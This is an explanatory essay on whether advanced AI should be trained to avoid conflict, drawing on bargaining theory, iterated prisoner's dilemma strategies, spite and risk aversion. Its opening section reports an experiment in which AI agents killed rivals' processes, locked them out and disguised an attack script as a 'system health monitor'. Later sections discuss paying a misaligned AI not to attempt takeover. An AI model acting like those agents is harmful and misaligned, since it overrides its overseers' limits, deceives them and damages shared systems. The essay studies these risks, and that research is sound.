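# Conflict-averse dispositions in advanced AI and the reduction of catastrophic risk

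## Bargaining, conflict and two ways to misjudge a rival

A conflict-averse disposition is an AI system's stable tendency to give up some expected gain to make conflict less likely or less severe. Conflict here means that parties destroy value by fighting or carrying out threats when some agreement would have left them all better off. Proponents of building this disposition into advanced AI expect AI systems to negotiate for companies, states and private people, sometimes over things worth fighting over, and they argue that a fight between very capable systems could do irreversible damage. Critics reply that a system known to be conflict-averse invites extortion, and that developers who leave the disposition out may gain at the expense of those who include it. Both sides draw on older theory that political scientists developed to explain wars between states.

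### A dispute between two agents

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which AI agents came into conflict. According to Machine's news report *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the agents shared one computer system and had incompatible orders to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they were killing one another's processes, locking rivals out of accounts and writing scripts that hunted down rival software. One agent disguised such a script as a "system health monitor". Others backed down, apologised in written notes, arranged a truce and asked for a human to step in. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) adds that three groups of agents took part,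 all on a single virtual machine. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the agents conflicting instructions, the test shows how such a dispute can escalate but not how often one would arise in ordinary use.

This becomes a bargaining problem when each agent has its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose two companies, A and B, jointly lease a computing cluster, and their contract does not settle who gets the spare capacity. Each company has an AI agent that can propose a split or try to seize everything by cutting the other company off. A's payoff, the value of an outcome to A, is the capacity it ends up with minus any damage the struggle does to its work.

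Some of the relevant facts about a party's strength, costs or resolve are private information, which means the other party cannot observe them. A's agent knows how badly a day of downtime would hurt A, while B's agent can only guess. If A's agent promises to take half and no more, B's agent also needs a reason to think the promise will still hold next month. A commitment binds a party's future action in a way that others can observe and believe, which a bare promise does not do.

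### Why a bargain should exist

Both companies would lose something in a lockout fight, so it is not obvious why two competent agents would ever have one. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked the same question about states. He set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the harm, and asked whether war could still break out between rational parties that take its harm into account. He showed that it is not enough for each side to expect to gain more than it loses, although this was a common explanation.

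Let the prize be worth 1, and let A win all of it with probability p if the two sides fight. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whoever wins. A's expected payoff from a fight is then p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. A does better with any share above p − cA than with a fight. B receives whatever A does not, so B does better with a settlement as long as A's share is below p + cB. Every split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better than fighting for both sides. Fearon calls this interval, which has width cA + cB, the bargaining range.

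With p = 0.5 and each side losing 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, each can expect 0.4 from a fight. Together they expect 0.8 of a prize worth 1, because fighting destroys the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting. If A is much stronger, say p = 0.8, the range moves up to 0.7–0.9 but keeps its width. So an imbalance of strength explains why one side gets the better deal, but not why the two would fight.

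The result needs three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and the parties can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon regards none of these as especially strong.

In bargaining between AI agents, the costs that matter are the ones the agents themselves count. An agent whose instructions reward only a finished job might treat the damage from a fight, including damage to its own principal, as close to nothing. As the costs that the agents count fall toward zero, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. Such an agent resembles a leader who orders a war whose costs fall on others. Fearon left that case out of his model, though he called it very important in practice. An agent that does count the costs may still fight. Machine quotes one of Anthropic's agents noting that revoking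 its rivals' access could harm "real colleagues", and then weighing that harm against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

### Why bargaining still fails

Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer. He puts most weight on two: a party may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, and the parties may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

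The first case is private information. With p = 0.5 and cA = 0.1 as before, A's agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing B's cost of fighting. That cost is 0.1 if B is robust, with backups that let it withstand a lockout, and 0.4 if B is fragile because it faces a deadline. Either kind of B would accept a demand of 0.6, but a robust B would fight a demand of 0.9. If A's agent thinks the two kinds equally likely, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, against 0.6 for the lower demand. A rational agent therefore demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of a fight. With these invented numbers, the higher demand is better as long as A's agent puts the chance of a robust B below 60 per cent. Fearon proved more generally that if A cannot learn B's costs and A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

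A's agent learns nothing if B's agent announces that B is robust, because a fragile B would announce the same thing. If A believed the claim, it would cut its demand from 0.9 to 0.6, so a fragile B has a reason to lie. To be believed, B has to do something that a fragile B would not dare to do, and such actions tend to be dangerous in themselves. States, for example, mobilise troops or stake their reputation in public.

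Fearon's main illustration is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because asking would have revealed how firmly Germany supported Austria.

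Hiding strength can do as much harm as exaggerating it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not share it without revealing how it planned to win. In the cluster example, if each agent believes it would win with probability 0.7, each holds out for a share of at least 0.6, and no split can satisfy both.

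*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not fix them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise treats good bargaining as a skill distinct from intelligence. It also lists causes of conflict outside the standard model, including intrinsically malevolent preferences and conflicting notions of fairness.

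Commitment problems can cause a fight even between parties that know everything about each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines them as an inability to make credible threats or promises. Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not help here, because the first betrayal kills the person who could retaliate.

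Suppose that in the cluster dispute whichever agent strikes first wins with probability 0.65, because an agent that has lost its access can do little in response. Striking first is then worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to either side. No split can give both of them 0.55, so no split is safe from a surprise attack, even though both would do better with an even division than with a fight in which neither had a head start. In general, no split is safe when striking first rather than being struck first raises an agent's chance of winning by more than the two sides' costs added together. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common among states, since the European powers of 1914 had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of splits both sides would accept, which makes every other problem harder to solve.

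He finds another version, preventive war, more important historically. Let the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and let A's chance of winning a fight rise from p1 now to p2 later. Once A is stronger, it will demand more, and nothing it promises today can stop it. The most that A can offer now is the whole of the current period's prize. B does better to attack at once if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²,

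where δ is the weight that each side gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and a fight that costs B a full period's prize, a rise in A's chances to about 0.57 is already enough. B does not have to fear an attack. What it fears is the peace that it would have to accept later. In fields where relative capability can change quickly, as in AI, a modest and fully anticipated shift could be a reason to fight.

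When the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, conceding it shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. The usual remedy is to restrict an agent's later actions or penalise it for breaking its word, using what *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) calls a commitment device.

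The remaining explanation is that some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much, because parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that a bargaining range exists even when the stake is indivisible, because a lottery with the same odds as the fight would spare both sides the damage of fighting. The loser might not honour the draw, however, which is again a commitment problem.

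### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In all these examples, each party knew what the other wanted, even if not how strong or determined the other was. Real parties often misjudge each other's aims as well. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways of doing this in a 1976 book. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on one of the book's chapters, compares them. Both concern the effects of firmness (refusing to concede and accepting a higher risk of conflict) and accommodation (conceding part of what is in dispute to avoid conflict).

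On the spiral model, firmness frightens or angers a rival whose aims were limited and mostly defensive, and the rival arms itself or hardens its position. The firm party concludes that it had been too mild and applies more pressure, until two sides with minor differences end up at war. On the deterrence model, the mistake is to accommodate an aggressive rival, which takes a concession as a sign that threats work and makes further demands. When the conceding party finally decides to resist, the rival no longer believes its warnings and pushes past what that party will tolerate.

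The First World War is the standard example of a spiral, and the appeasement of Hitler is the standard example for deterrence. Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and were at war with it a year later. Neither case fits its model neatly. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, suspected that Germany would probably have fought in 1914 even if it had known that Britain would join in. He also thought that reading Hitler correctly would have brought war earlier and on better terms for his opponents, but would not have prevented it. He still used both models to describe real dynamics, though the history gives little support to either as a general rule.

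In the cluster dispute, firmness by B can prevent a fight or cause one, depending on what A's agent wants. B's agent, worried about a lockout, makes backups and prepares a script that could cut A off. Suppose A's agent wants as much as it can get and was about to demand 0.9 because it guessed that B was fragile. When it sees the preparations, it decides that B is robust and asks for 0.6 instead, which avoids a fight. Now suppose A's agent wants only an even split. It sees that B could strike first, and where striking first gives an advantage, the safest course may be to lock B out before B does the same. An unprompted concession by B would have had the opposite effects, reassuring an agent that wanted an even split and encouraging one that wanted as much as it could get.

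As Jervis put it, the two models differ mostly in what they assume about the other side's intentions, which are hard to establish. Asking a rival about its intentions is of limited use, though the United States tried it with Stalin soon after 1945. Reading the rival's internal messages would be better, but a rival that knew about the access could tailor them to the reader. Growing hostility is also inconclusive. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s in what looked like a spiral, but on Jervis's reading the threats mostly revealed goals that were incompatible from the start.

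According to a list from MIT OpenCourseWare, accommodation is riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, and when the concession would help it take more. The list also includes whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor and its own claims as illegitimate. A state that has convinced itself that it has been wronged may respond to firmness as a defensive state would. Much of the answer therefore depends on what the rival believes, which is what made the question difficult in the first place.

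The two errors may not be equally common. Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because leaders assume that their own peaceful intentions are plain to everyone. When American troops advanced toward the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China would understand that it was in no danger, but China entered the war. Anthropic's agents made a similar mistake. According to a passage of the company's text quoted by skybrian-links, all the tested models were quick to assume that the others were impeding them on purpose. Some stopped fighting after they recognised that what they had taken for hostility was a conflict between their instructions. The instructions really were incompatible, so this was not a pure spiral, but misreading motives made the conflict worse.

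None of this provides a rule for telling the two situations apart. In *How I Got Here*, a memoir written more than forty years after the book, Jervis (2020) recalled starting out with a strong bias toward deterrence and gaining sympathy for the spiral model as he studied more cases. He still described his conclusions about the Cold War, the conflict that had first drawn him to the question, as "fluid".

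### The choice this leaves to a developer

A government that misjudges a rival can change course as evidence comes in, but a developer shapes an AI system's disposition before the system has met any of its rivals, and every copy then has the same disposition. Machine reports that Anthropic found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices in similar circumstances, so a bad decision by one agent is likely to be repeated by others. An error about what rivals are like would therefore recur across many disputes.

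Jervis advised states that cannot read their rivals to look for policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. Such a policy would combine a visible willingness to fight with reassurance and real attention to the other side's interests. He added that neither politicians nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this. An AI system that could do it would be better than one that leans toward either concession or firmness. Until someone can build one, the developer has to decide which way the system should err. A system that concedes readily may calm a frightened rival but look weak to an aggressive one. Holding firm may discourage the aggressive rival, but the frightened one may see it as a threat. The choice depends on how common each kind of rival is and how much harm each mistake would do.

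## What it means for an AI system to be averse to conflict

A developer who wants a system to err toward accommodation still has to decide what to train, because "conflict-averse" can describe at least five properties. A system may give great weight to the damage a fight would do. It may follow a policy of conceding when another party challenges it. It may be forgiving and resume cooperating after another party has apparently turned hostile. It may lack spite, the desire for another party's loss for its own sake. Or it may be averse to risk and prefer a smaller sure gain to a gamble with a higher average gain. A system can have one of these properties without the rest, and they sometimes lead to opposite actions.

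### Counting the damage and conceding by rule

In the cluster dispute, the odds are even and a fight would do 0.1 of damage to each side, so A's agent accepts any share above 0.4. If its developer trains it to count damage to A at three times the real size, it values a fight at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and accepts any share above 0.2. The bargaining range then widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.6.

The extra weight also leads the agent to demand less. When A's agent could not tell whether B was robust or fragile, its best move was to demand 0.9 and accept an even chance of a fight. With tripled costs, that demand is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, less than the 0.6 it can get for certain, so it demands 0.6 and there is no fight. With these numbers, any cost multiplier above two has this effect.

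An agent of this kind still responds to circumstances. If each side would lose only 0.01 by fighting, it holds out for 0.47. Its values also don't rule out an attack. If locking B out today would do less damage than a long struggle next month, an agent that cares mainly about limiting damage has a reason to strike first.

An agent can follow a policy of conceding without holding any view about how damaging conflict is. If it accepts whatever the other side last proposed, it gives way whether the fight would be ruinous or trivial. The agent that triples its costs will fight if B offers it less than 0.2, but an unconditional policy of conceding has no such minimum. A developer could add a limit, for example by letting the agent concede at most a tenth of what is in dispute, or concede only once to the same rival. Two systems that both "tend to concede" may therefore have very different limits.

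### Forgiveness after an apparent attack

Forgiveness matters when parties deal with each other repeatedly and sometimes make mistakes. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but when the rounds continue, the prospect of retaliation can keep both players cooperating.

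Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and its behaviour is easy to predict. However, it forgives a player only after that player has gone back to cooperating.

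That is not enough when moves can go wrong. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and B defects once by accident. In the next round, A copies the defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Another accident either restores cooperation or leads to steady defection, where each gets 1. If accidents are rare and equally likely to hit any move, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. The average is then 2.25, however rare the accidents are.

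Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe a remedy called generous tit-for-tat, which they trace to Molander (1985) and Nowak and Sigmund (1992). This strategy always answers cooperation with cooperation but answers defection with defection only some of the time. At these payoffs, it leaves one defection in three unpunished.

The figure of one in three comes from asking how much forgiveness a player can afford before the opponent starts to take advantage. Let q be the probability of forgiving a defection, and suppose that the opponent cares as much about the next round as about this one. By defecting once and then cooperating again, the opponent gains 5 − 3 = 2 straight away. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q and gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3(1 − q). The defection does not pay as long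 as

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

An opponent that defected in every round would average 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is below 3 when q is less than 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so it is the one that applies. It is the highest rate of forgiveness that still gives the opponent no reason to defect. It also ends feuds quickly, since an accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliations before cooperation resumes.

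The safe rate depends on the payoffs. It would fall to one in six if the reward for a lone defection were 5.5 instead of 5. Generosity also lowers a player's score against an opponent that always defects. Against such an opponent, generous tit-for-tat averages 2/3 and the defector averages 7/3. Boerlijst and colleagues note that the strategy does badly among defectors and needs another strategy to establish cooperation first.

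Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, deals with accidents while still punishing every unprovoked defection by others. It tracks each player's standing, which a player loses by defecting without provocation and regains by cooperating. If B defects by accident, B accepts A's retaliation in the next round and cooperates anyway. A stays in good standing because the retaliation was justified, and both cooperate in the following round. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these approaches using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to accidents. Against players that had adapted, contrition restored cooperation even faster.

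Contrition fails, however, when a player misperceives the other's standing. If A wrongly believes that B is in bad standing, A defects and considers itself justified. B sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates, which A takes for fresh aggression. As Boerlijst and colleagues point out, the two then fall into the same cycle of retaliation that traps tit-for-tat players. Anthropic's agents were closer to this case, since they mistook conflicting instructions for deliberate obstruction. An agent that believes it is the injured party sees no reason for contrition, so a system that often misreads motives also needs some generosity.

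Forgiving strategies succeed in some simulated populations but not in others. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues simulated populations of simple strategies in a version of the game where players take turns and sometimes make errors. Some populations settled into a cooperative mixture dominated by a strategy the researchers named Forgiver. Others ended in constant defection or in Grim, a strategy that never cooperates again after the other player defects.

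### Spite

None of these strategies assumes that a player wants its opponent to do badly. To add spite to the model, let A's agent value an outcome at

A's payoff − s × B's payoff,

where s measures how much it values B's loss. In the cluster dispute, a split that gives A a share x is then worth x − s(1 − x), and a fight is worth (p − cA) − s(1 − p − cB). Setting the two equal shows that A's agent will fight unless its share is at least

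p − (cA − s·cB)/(1 + s).

With s = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 on each side, the smallest share the agent will accept rises from 0.4 to about 0.47. If B would lose 0.4 in a fight, it rises to about 0.57. The agent then turns down an even split, even though a fight would leave its own company with only 0.4 on average, because it counts B's losses as a benefit. When both agents are equally spiteful, the width of the bargaining range is (cA + cB)(1 − s)/(1 + s), which reaches zero at s = 1. When s is above 1, no split satisfies both agents, though many would satisfy the companies they represent.

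The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict and large-scale suffering involving AI, has studied where spiteful preferences might come from. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. Their definition covers agents that are spiteful toward everyone, toward one group, or only toward those they think have wronged them.

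Of the four ways Macé and colleagues describe in which training might produce spite, the most direct is competition. If developers keep whichever of several agents scores highest, an agent can succeed by damaging the others as well as by improving its own play. Spite can also help an agent by influencing its opponents, since a rival that expects it to accept heavy losses in a fight is more likely to give in. A system that imitates people may pick up their vengefulness, and research they cite suggests that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

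The remaining route is faulty generalisation. Suppose agents in training learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment. If the threat works, no agent has to carry it out, so training never corrects its harshness. A system trained this way may then apply the full punishment the first time someone provokes it after deployment.

Some of the remedies look easy to implement. Developers could score agents on absolute results, replace win-or-lose games with tasks that teach the same skills, filter vindictive examples out of the training data, and search for situations that bring out spite so they can penalise it. Macé and colleagues target preferences because agents tend to preserve them, so a system that had never acquired spite might stay free of it even if its other goals turned out wrong. They are not confident that this would work, because nobody knows how reliably the motives a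 system forms early in training shape its final goals.

Spite is also hard to detect, because developers will want a system to punish uncooperative behaviour in some cases. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), a language model that had begun a game cooperatively responded to an aggressive move by giving up four points of its own to lower its opponent's score. The paper calls this spite, but a single exchange cannot rule out retaliation meant to deter further aggression. A better test would be whether the model still punishes when the game is over and nobody will learn of the punishment, so that it cannot deter anyone.

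### Aversion to risk

A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff. Suppose an agent values money by its square root and can choose between a sure sum and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to it, the same as a sure 25, so it prefers any larger sure sum, although the gamble pays 50 on average. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may make such a choice because it dislikes uncertainty or because each extra unit of money is less useful to it. Current proposals for training risk-averse AI rely on this diminishing usefulness.

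Risk aversion usually makes an agent more willing to settle, because a fight is usually a gamble. Suppose a fight destroys a fifth of the prize and the winner takes the rest. At even odds each side gets 0.4 on average, but the square-root agent would settle for a sure 0.2, the same minimum share as the agent that triples its costs. The two agents behave differently when the peaceful option is the uncertain one. Suppose A's agent can either seize a sure 0.6 or accept a deal for 0.9 that B will honour with probability 0.7, with nothing for A if B breaks it. The deal averages 0.63, so a risk-neutral agent, which maximises the average, accepts it. The square-root agent's expected utility is 0.66 from the deal and 0.77 from the seizure, so it attacks.

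In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose risk aversion as protection against a different conflict, one between people and an AI system whose goals have turned out wrong. They would pay such a system to cooperate. If it is risk-neutral and gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe will do. A square-root agent would still hold out for a quarter, even if it trusted the payment completely. They recommend a utility function that levels off:

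u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of caution. They use α = 0.01 as their running example. An agent with this function prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and puts the chance that people will pay it at just 51 per cent, an offer of about $394 is enough, which comes to roughly ten cents a day. The sum is so small because $394 already gives the agent 98 per cent of the utility it could get from owning everything.

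When the stakes are large, such an agent cares little about the size of its share and picks whichever option is most likely to leave it with a few hundred dollars. It therefore prefers peace only while it trusts a settlement more than its own chances of victory, so this disposition offers no protection against a system that is nearly certain to win. Too much risk aversion can also discourage cooperation. In Forethought's example, an overly risk-averse system steals $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

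Developers would probably have to train this property in deliberately, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the newest models were close to risk-neutral. Developers can only offer small gambles in training, so the caution has to carry over to far larger stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of cases with astronomical stakes. After training on small gambles, it did so in 46 to 67 per cent, depending on the training method. This is a large effect, but even the best method failed in about a third of cases, which is too often for a safeguard to be reliable.

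In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a first-person description of a character that is "risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to act as if that description were always in front of them. For two of the four, the best versions generalised better than models trained on sample gambles when the form of the decision changed. One of the others became too cautious and turned down favourable bets.

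All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate reward, at least in their answers to test questions. If that carried over to behaviour, training for caution could undo some of the benefit by weakening the concern for the future that keeps repeated dealings peaceful. For example, if defecting against tit-for-tat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, a player that values the next round at less than two-thirds of the present one still gains by defecting.

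### Four hard cases

An agent that never attacks first but always retaliates is averse to starting conflicts but not to continuing them. It may have no spite, and it gives up whatever it could have gained by a surprise attack. But if it retaliates permanently, as the Grim strategy does, one misread signal is enough to start a conflict that never ends. A developer who also wants the agent to be averse to continuing conflicts has to make it forgiving.

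An agent that yields to every demand will rarely be in a fight, but we can't infer its values from its compliance, since it could be spiteful and simply following a rule. Agents like it also change which strategies work best for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2005 tournament, closely modeled on Axelrod's, in which tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. One of the two best entries used its opening moves to identify its opponent's strategy. To lose few points while doing this, it gave up the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators, and it won only because its designer had correctly guessed that there would be few of them. If there had been more, a program that looked for them and exploited them would have done better.

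An agent that makes no threats and refuses to give in to them could still be strongly averse to conflict by four of the five tests, though not by the test of whether it concedes. Suppose that B's agent demands an extra tenth of the cluster and commits itself to wiping A's backups if A refuses, although the wipe would gain B nothing. A's agent may forgive mistakes, split spare capacity evenly and give full weight to the loss of the backups, yet still refuse and accept the risk that B will carry out the threat. The difficulty in practice is recognising a threat. If B's agent says that B will lease capacity elsewhere unless it gets a better deal, B's departure may hurt A just as much, but B would be protecting its own interests and not harming A to force compliance.

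The last case is an agent that readily concedes its user's money but holds on to its own. This would become a practical concern if companies paid AI systems, as Thornley and MacAskill suggest. Their proposal covers only resources that the AI controls. They argue that a suitable payment scheme could make the same AI risk-neutral with its user's money, much as hedge funds use bonuses to make cautious traders take risks with the fund's money. Dhoot and colleagues found that the caution they had trained carried over strongly to computing time in some models but only weakly to a user's money. So an agent that is careful with its own wealth can still be careless with its user's. If it gives away the user's money to avoid a fight in which it might lose its own, the user bears the loss. A useful definition of conflict aversion therefore has to specify whose losses the agent counts and whose property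 it may concede.

These cases separate two proposals that the phrase "conflict-averse AI" tends to conflate. Removing spite takes away a motive that serves no principal, and it leaves the system free to refuse threats and to retaliate when that would deter. The main drawback, which Macé and colleagues acknowledge, is that a system known to lack spite may get worse offers. In the cluster dispute, with costs of 0.1 on each side, removing a spite weight of 0.5 lowers the smallest share A's agent will accept from about 0.47 to 0.4. Even if B knew this and took full advantage, A would lose only about 0.07 of the prize. Macé and colleagues expect the real effect to be small, because rivals often cannot observe a system's preferences or will have settled on their own conduct beforehand. They judge the change moderately more likely to help than to harm. Defenders of removing spite mostly have to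 show that training can do it and that the result lasts.

If an AI system yields to threats, its principal can lose everything in dispute, and rivals have a reason to make more threats. Successfully training the system to yield would not solve this problem, since a system that yields reliably is the easiest to exploit. Defenders of yielding have to show that the fights it prevents would do more harm than the concessions and the further threats that result.

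## The argument that irreversible conflict justifies accommodation

The case for yielding rests on a comparison between two mistakes. A system that concedes to a rival it could safely have resisted loses part of what was in dispute. A system that resists a rival it should have reassured may start a fight that nobody can undo. The argument runs as follows:

- Very capable AI systems could still end up fighting one another.
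- The losses from such a fight could be vast and permanent.
- The losses from conceding are usually smaller, and the loser can usually recover from them.
- Designers should therefore accept more errors of weakness in order to avoid errors of aggression.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have done much to support the argument's claims about conflict, but they do not draw its conclusion about concessions.

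### Whether very capable systems would still fight

One doubt is that systems clever enough to do this much damage would also be clever enough to avoid it. Clifton examines this doubt in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). The essay concerns artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It adds miscoordination to the two causes of war that Fearon stressed, private information and the inability to commit. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own, and Fearon assumed that the parties would settle on a peaceful equilibrium whenever one existed. Clifton assumes only that each party does its best given what it expects of the others, and those expectations can be wrong.

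The usual reply is that software, unlike states, can show a rival exactly how it will decide. Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a simple demonstration that Tennenholtz published in 2004. Two players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each submit a program, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. Suppose A's program cooperates if B's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3 points each. If B submits different code, A's program defects and B gets at most 1 point. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, so both cooperate in a game where they would normally both defect.

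Inspection could also remove the private information that made a fight likely in the cluster dispute. A's agent demanded 0.9 there because it could not tell whether B was robust or fragile. If B's agent could prove how well B would withstand a lockout, it would do so whenever B was robust, because the proof would lower A's demand to 0.6. If B's agent offered no proof, A's agent could infer that B was fragile and demand 0.9 without risking a fight.

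This fails if the proof would expose a weakness that the other side could exploit. Clifton suggests that the agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report only what the bargain requires. A country might reveal its military strength, including secret technology, in exchange for a binding promise that its rival will not use what it learns. The two would then draw lots, with each side's chance of winning the same as in a war. According to Clifton, agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an equilibrium in which nothing is wasted.

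So the reply is right about agents with unlimited powers of this kind, but Clifton doubts that real systems would have them in time. A system may need a long time to rebuild itself so that others can read it, and it may be unable to spare the effort while racing against rivals. Systems may be able to start a ruinous fight well before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Some facts may also be hard to prove to others. If the only way to learn how hard a civilisation would fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computation, there is no short proof to offer. Even systems that can read each other's code may be unable to confirm that the code controls the machine. The 2020 agenda gives the example of two robots that move by pressing buttons, which could verify each other's programs without verifying that the programs control the buttons.

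Transparency also does not solve the timing problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2026 agenda on bargaining between AIs, imagines two systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. To avoid this, they could make each commitment lapse if the two are incompatible. But a rival that sees the escape clause can exploit it by demanding more, which gives both systems a reason to leave it out.

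Partial progress might even make matters worse because, as Clifton points out, more credible commitments could embolden agents to make more threats. He reports that some of the Center's internal modelling supports this.

Experiments provide little evidence of how likely such fights are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes several from 2024, which used models far weaker than today's. In one, 15 language models managed a shared fishery, a pasture or industrial pollution, and even the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. In another, models ran eight simulated countries, and all five models studied showed some escalation even when peaceful options were available.

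A third experiment gives more direct evidence on whether capability is enough. Populations of agents played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. Agents based on Claude cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, while those based on Gemini were often below 60 per cent. Because the models had similar capabilities at the start, the gap suggests that disposition affects cooperation independently of capability.

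All this makes it credible that very capable systems could fight, but it does not show how likely a fight is, and the rest of the argument depends on that probability.

### Severity and permanence

Clifton's agenda states that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of those involved, since stronger parties can destroy more. He doesn't estimate how much the losses would grow.

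Higher stakes can also make parties more careful. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each drives straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred games. If each would instead lose 1,000 in a crash, each drives straight one time in a thousand, and the chance of a crash falls to one in a million. Each driver's expected loss from crashes drops from 0.1 to 0.001, even though a crash is a hundred times worse. A result by Fey and Ramsay, which Clifton's agenda cites, is consistent with this. In their model of two states that know the costs of war but not each other's strength, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough.

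That reassurance depends on the drivers counting the full harm of a crash and predicting each other well. A driver facing the 1,000-point crash does better to drive on if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will swerve. Two overconfident drivers can both be that sure, and Clifton notes that rationality alone does not rule this out. Both drivers may also leave out the harm to everyone else, which could be the largest part.

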